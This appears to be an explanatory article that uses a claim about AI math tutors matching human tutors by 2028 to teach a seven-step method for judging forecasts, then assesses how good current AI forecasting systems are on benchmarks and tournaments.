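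The case for modest effects rests on obstacles that better models don't remove. Breast screening software had approval, public funding and most of the market for years, but it never helped doctors find more cancer. Patients will still want to talk to a person, and courts will still want to hold someone responsible for mistakes. When a service gets cheaper, people often buy more of it, as they did with scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the example of accountants, whom many expected spreadsheets to replace in the 1990s but who moved into advisory work instead. The share of companies reporting an effect on profits also didn't rise in 2026, even though models improved enormously, which suggests that companies need more than better models.

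The argument that AI's predicted effects will still come, only later than predicted, is stronger for work done entirely on a computer, where mistakes are easy to find and nobody needs a license. Programming is the clearest case. In jobs where someone is legally responsible for another person, modest effects are more likely over the next five years, even if AI does several of the tasks very well. A private tutor who teaches adults online is closer to the programmer, while a classroom teacher is much closer to the radiologist, because a school needs an adult in charge of thirty children whether or not software can explain fractions better.

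## How to judge a confident claim about the next few years

Suppose somebody says confidently, "By the end of 2028, AI will tutor secondary mathematics as well as a human tutor." A listener can work out how far to believe this in seven steps, using only simple arithmetic. Unless a source is named, the probabilities below are examples chosen to keep the sums easy, not estimates of what will happen.

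### Step 1: Split the claim into questions with clear answers

As it stands, the claim is almost impossible to prove wrong. In December 2028, the person who made it could point out that in 2024 models beat the expert tutors in MRBench at locating math mistakes. A critic could reply that most students ignore the AI tutor their school provides. Both could be right, because one is describing test performance and the other what happens in ordinary schools.

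Two more precise questions cover most of what a school or a parent would want to know:

- **Parity:** By the end of 2028, will researchers publish a randomized trial showing that secondary students learn no less math from an AI tutor than from trained human tutors? The trial must last at least a term, give both groups the same number of minutes, use an outside standardized test and set a margin of 0.05 SD in advance. No human may edit the AI's messages.
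- **Weekly use:** Will a nationally representative survey in 2028 find that at least half of American secondary students use an AI chatbot every week to help them learn math?

The parity question needs a rule for conflicting trials, such as letting the largest one decide, and a rule for what happens if there is no trial. The simplest is to count no trial as a "no". But a trial with that margin needs about 2,470 students in each group, so a "no" could mean either that AI tutors fell short or that nobody funded a trial. A one-term trial that starts in September 2027 leaves about a year for publication, and the Harvard physics trial took 17 months to appear in a journal, so early versions posted online should count.

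It also helps to ask forecasters whether the AI will pass if such a trial appears by the deadline. They cancel this conditional question if no trial appears, so the answer depends only on how well the AI does.

The weekly-use question needs a named survey, because surveys on this subject give quite different figures. Pew Research found that 54% of American teenagers used chatbots for schoolwork (reported in Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*). The research organization RAND found that the share of high schoolers using AI for homework rose from 49% to 63% during 2025, according to K-12 Dive's summary of *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026). In August 2026, a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, put the figure for teenagers at seven in ten. So a prediction that most teenagers will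 use AI for schoolwork has already come true.

Using AI for schoolwork is also different from being tutored by it. Zimmermann reports in *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens* that 63% of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use it to get an answer. A student who pastes in a worksheet every Sunday night counts as a weekly user but isn't being tutored.

PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, has better wording. Its 2025 questionnaire listed using chatbots "to help me learn" separately from using them to summarize a text, research a topic or draft an assignment, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD member countries used chatbots to help them learn at least once a week. But the questionnaire had no separate question about math, and the next round of PISA is in 2029, too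 late for this question.

Common Sense Media is a more practical source because it plans to repeat its surveys regularly. In March 2026 it found that 85% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who used AI had used it for schoolwork, and that about half of them did so weekly (Prothero (2026), in *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help*). The survey would need an extra item on learning math. If no survey in 2028 has one, the fairest rule is to cancel the question.

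### Step 2: Choose the past cases to compare it with

Even an easy question can have several base rates. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (November 2021), lecture notes for a forecasting course, considered the chance that Joe Biden would be president three years later. American presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, which gives 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the five presidents who left office sooner than that raises the figure to 49 of 53, or 92%. Biden's age was a reason to try a third base rate, the death rate among 78-year-old men.

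For AI tutoring, the choice of which past record to start from matters far more. Four predictions of a large change across schools have reached their deadlines, and all four were wrong. But most forecasts of what AI would be able to do expected slower progress than occurred. Skeptics can get the answer they want by starting from the first record, and enthusiasts by starting from the second. To avoid this, a reader can ask what would have to happen for the claim to come true, then look for past cases in which the same sort of thing had to happen.

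| Question | Best past cases | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Will teachers rate AI replies as highly as expert tutors' replies? | Forecasts of AI capability | Perhaps sooner than most people expect |
| Will students in a trial learn as much from AI as from tutors? | Earlier trials of software against human tutors | Unclear, because there are few good ones |
| Will half of students use any chatbot weekly for math? | The spread of chatbots among students | Quite possible |
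| Will half of students use an AI tutor from their school every week? | Use of earlier school software | Unlikely |
| Will schools reorganize math teaching around AI? | Past predictions of large changes to schools | Very unlikely by 2028 |

The question of when AI will match human teachers and tutors falls between the two records. A better model helps, but the result depends on what students learn, which is much harder to improve than a test score. A trial doesn't require schools to reorganize, though, because the researchers arrange the sessions. The failed predictions of Edison and Papert are therefore poor comparisons, and earlier trials against human tutors are better ones.

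How to judge a claim about weekly use depends mostly on whether any chatbot counts. According to Small, 13% of American teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, and chatbot use has roughly quadrupled since then. More than 40% now get help from chatbots with math problems, though not necessarily every week. If only a tutor supplied by the school counts, the better comparison is the math platform that 5% of students used for the recommended time.

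Forecasters disagree about how much weight to give the record of AI capability forecasts. Scott Alexander reports on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts told him that this and similar errors should count as one large error, and that forecasts might be more accurate from now on. Others suspect that base rates work badly for AI. Someone who agrees with the first group has less reason to adjust the next forecast toward an earlier date.

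### Step 3: Turn the count into a starting probability

If something has never happened in eight tries, the raw base rate is 0%, which is clearly too confident. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is a simple correction. If the event happened k times in n past cases, the chance that it happens next time is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative also uses, assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the first case. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the list.

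Suppose a forecaster finds eight earlier trials that were good enough that they could have passed the parity test, but none did. The rule gives (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 10%, as the chance that the next such trial will pass. The forecaster can use this figure to answer the conditional version of the question.

The rule treats the eight trials as separate pieces of evidence. If five of them tested the same product, and it bored students in the same way each time, those five are closer to one failure than to five. Counting them as one leaves four independent failures and raises the answer to 1/6, or 17%. Similarly, the four big misses in school technology give 17%, but counting each of Edison's deadlines separately would lower that to 11%.

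Another weakness, raised in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, is that the rule doesn't account for improving technology, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones. For example, a failed trial of a 2023 chatbot is only weak evidence about how a 2028 chatbot would perform.

When there are very few real cases, the imaginary ones largely determine the estimate. In reality, hardly any trial has been large enough to pass the parity test, and the rule gives 1/2, or 50%, for an empty list. A chapter of a forecasting course book, also called *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, uses the example of the first American president. Before George Washington took office, the rule would have given a 50% chance that he would resign, which seems far too high.

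The remedy is to take the starting rate from a wider class of cases. Of the 67 promising education programs that the US Department of Education funded, 18% worked at scale. A forecaster could apply that rate to the two imaginary cases by adding 0.36 successes instead of 1. The formula becomes (k + 0.36) / (n + 2), which gives 18% before any cases are observed and about 4% after eight failures. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* develops a more elaborate method of this kind to estimate when AI will match people at most kinds of work. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* also recommends using background knowledge when a forecaster has good reason to expect a long wait but has watched for only a short time.

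The wider class has to be sensible. Working at scale isn't the same as matching a tutor, so the 18% is a rough guess. The rest of the example uses 10%.

### Step 4: Update with new evidence

New evidence should change the probability of a claim according to how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10%, for example, means odds of 1 to 9.

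Suppose Eedi Labs' second trial finds that supervised AI matches human experts on its standardized test. The forecaster thinks this result had a 60% chance if unsupervised AI is going to pass a parity trial, and a 15% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 15 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 ÷ (4 + 9), or about 31%.

The same two guesses also determine how far a bad result should lower confidence in the claim. Failure to draw level has a 40% chance if the claim is true and an 85% chance if it is false, so it would lower the claim's probability from 10% to 5%. A forecaster should write down both guesses before seeing the result, because otherwise it is too easy to treat good news as decisive and explain away bad news.

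Impressive evidence can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose a new model breaks the record on TutorBench. Better test scores are likely whether or not AI will pass the parity trial. If the new record had a 90% chance of happening if AI will pass and an 80% chance if it won't, the probability that AI passes rises only from 10% to 11%.

A common mistake is to count one piece of evidence twice. A forecaster may hear about the same trial from a press release, a newspaper article and a conference talk. If the forecaster starts at odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by four for each of two reports, the result is 16 to 9, or 64%. Counting the trial once gives 4 to 9, or about 31%.

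### Step 5: Multiply the steps that an effect requires

Effect forecasts usually need several things to happen. For example, half of American secondary students might use an AI math tutor from their school every week by the end of 2028 if:

- AI tutors become good enough for teachers to trust them without supervision (80%);
- most secondary schools then supply one for math (50%);
- enough students then use it to reach half of all students (40%).

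Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%. Each step sounds fairly plausible, so readers can easily overlook how unlikely all three are together.

But the method can also give answers that are much too low. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six chances gives about 2%. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Trump had passed four stages by late March 2016. By Silver's original numbers, Trump's chance of passing the other two was 25%, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

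Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* blames Silver's failure to allow for dependence between the stages. A candidate who survives four rounds is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to survive the fifth. Yudkowsky named this error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. This is hard in practice because people who try to imagine those steps succeeding still don't adjust their later estimates enough, as *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) discusses.

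In the tutoring example, a forecaster looking at schools today might give a 40% chance that most of them will supply an AI tutor and a 30% chance that enough students will use it. Multiplying these by the 80% for the first step gives just under 10%. But if AI tutors became good enough for teachers to trust, and most schools then paid for them, students would probably find them more useful than today's products. The original list therefore uses 50% and 40% instead.

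A long list of steps can make a prediction look less likely than it is. If eight steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 17%. Anyone who wants a prediction to look hopeless can keep dividing it into smaller steps, because few people will give a step a 98% chance, even when it is nearly certain.

The other common error is to leave out routes to the predicted outcome. Schools often buy software before there is good evidence for it, so they can supply a tutor before teachers trust it, and the first step isn't strictly necessary. If the question counts any chatbot, students don't need their schools to supply one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that half of students will use chatbots weekly for math even if the school route fails. The total is then 0.16 + (0.84 × 0.30), or about 41%, with the omitted route adding about 25 percentage points to the school route's 16.

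The parity question also requires multiplying probabilities. If there is a 40% chance that somebody publishes a suitable trial in time, and a 31% chance that AI passes it, the chance of both is about 12%. Most of the other 88% comes from the 60% chance that nobody publishes a suitable trial in time.

### Step 6: Consider who is making the claim

A forecaster's good record counts most when the earlier forecasts were about the same kind of question as the new one. Hinton was fairly accurate about what AI would do with medical scans but badly wrong about how many radiologists hospitals would need. Similarly, a computer scientist who correctly predicted AI's progress in mathematics is worth listening to about whether AI can write good hints, but not necessarily about whether 14-year-olds will read them.

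People who sell AI tutors have an interest in predicting that AI tutors will soon be excellent. They may still be right, and they often know things that outsiders don't. But their prediction is informative only if they might not have made it had their data looked worse. If a company's founder would promise parity with human tutors by 2028 whatever the internal data showed, the promise shouldn't change our estimate of how likely that is. A trial that the founder publishes and other people can check counts as evidence in the usual way.

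In July 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own test. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objected that the two groups had never answered the same questions. Hatch's company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it loses business if AI is just as good. But the objection is correct, and the institute confirmed that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters had no questions in common.

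Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and who had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The writer's change of mind helps Preseen, but the article also goes against the company's interest by describing AI's recent tournament wins, including Preseen's third place, as more like exhibition results than strict contests.

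### Step 7: Write down a number and score it

The forecaster in the example would now write down 12% for parity, 31% for parity if there is a trial, and 41% for weekly use of any chatbot, with the date and the main reasons. Anyone who says "AI will definitely do this" should give a number too. If they say 90% for parity and the answer is "no", their Brier score on that question is 0.81 and the forecaster's is 0.01. If the answer is "yes", their score is 0.01 and the forecaster's is 0.77.

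One result in 2028 will hardly show which of them is the better judge. Shorter questions along the way build a record sooner:

- Will Eedi Labs publish the results of its second trial by June 2027?
- Will any model score above 80% on TutorBench by the end of 2027?
- Will Common Sense Media's next survey find more weekly use for schoolwork than the last one did?

Forecasters can change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but the old number has to stay on record next to the new one, and the reasons should too. Telling the Future points out that decision-makers need to know what would make an outcome more or less likely, which a probability alone doesn't show. A school considering ending its contract with human tutors should care a lot about whether a 12% forecast reflects doubts about AI or about research funding.

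### Using AI to make the forecast

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that makes it search for information, break a question into parts and combine several estimates. According to an Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

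The best AI systems are now very good at short-term forecasting questions. The top system on ForecastBench in July, from Cassi AI, scored so close to the superforecasters that chance could easily explain the difference. On September 5, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other bots took second and fifth place. One man in Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours.

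*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct contest between ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is practically a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027, which now looks reasonable. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse than the professionals, so averaging every available AI is a bad idea.

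The ForecastBench result is less solid. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute planned a new round with them for fall 2026. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see an earlier market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries would have done better by repeating that price. After a correction for the number of entries, none clearly beat the market price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

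ForecastBench also tests some basic models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, while answering 50% every time would have scored 50. The gap is probably smaller for the best systems, which have search tools that these models lack. Still, there is unlikely to be a busy market on whether an AI tutor will pass a parity trial, so an AI forecaster would probably have to predict the result without this very useful information.

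The claim about 2028 also combines several kinds of question that AI forecasters have had little testing on. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as whether AI will pass a trial if there is one. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expect AI to get gradually better at these questions as it gets smarter, but that top superforecasters are still ahead. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, just as people have. Telling them to assume faster progress doesn't help, because they raise every AI-related estimate without working out what that progress would lead to.

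Nobody knows much about how accurate AI forecasters are over several years, because good ones haven't existed for long enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that good calibration on precise, short-term questions may not carry over to distant or vague ones, whether the forecasts come from crowds or from AI.

AI forecasters can make the mistakes in step 5 too. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's system a question, running to 2040, about a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The system gave a 7% chance, partly because of a "conjunctive chain of requirements". That may be a good answer, but a reader should check whether each requirement is necessary and whether the system missed another route.

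For a claim like the one about math tutoring, AI is most useful for research. It can find past cases for step 2, look for gaps in the resolution criteria and forecast the short questions in step 7. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one tournament question, which few human forecasters could have done. Asking for the parts and the whole in separate conversations is a good check on an AI's longer forecasts. If it gives a 50% chance that a parity trial will appear, a 40% chance that AI will pass the trial if it appears, and a 35% chance of both, at least one of those numbers is wrong, because the first two imply 20%.
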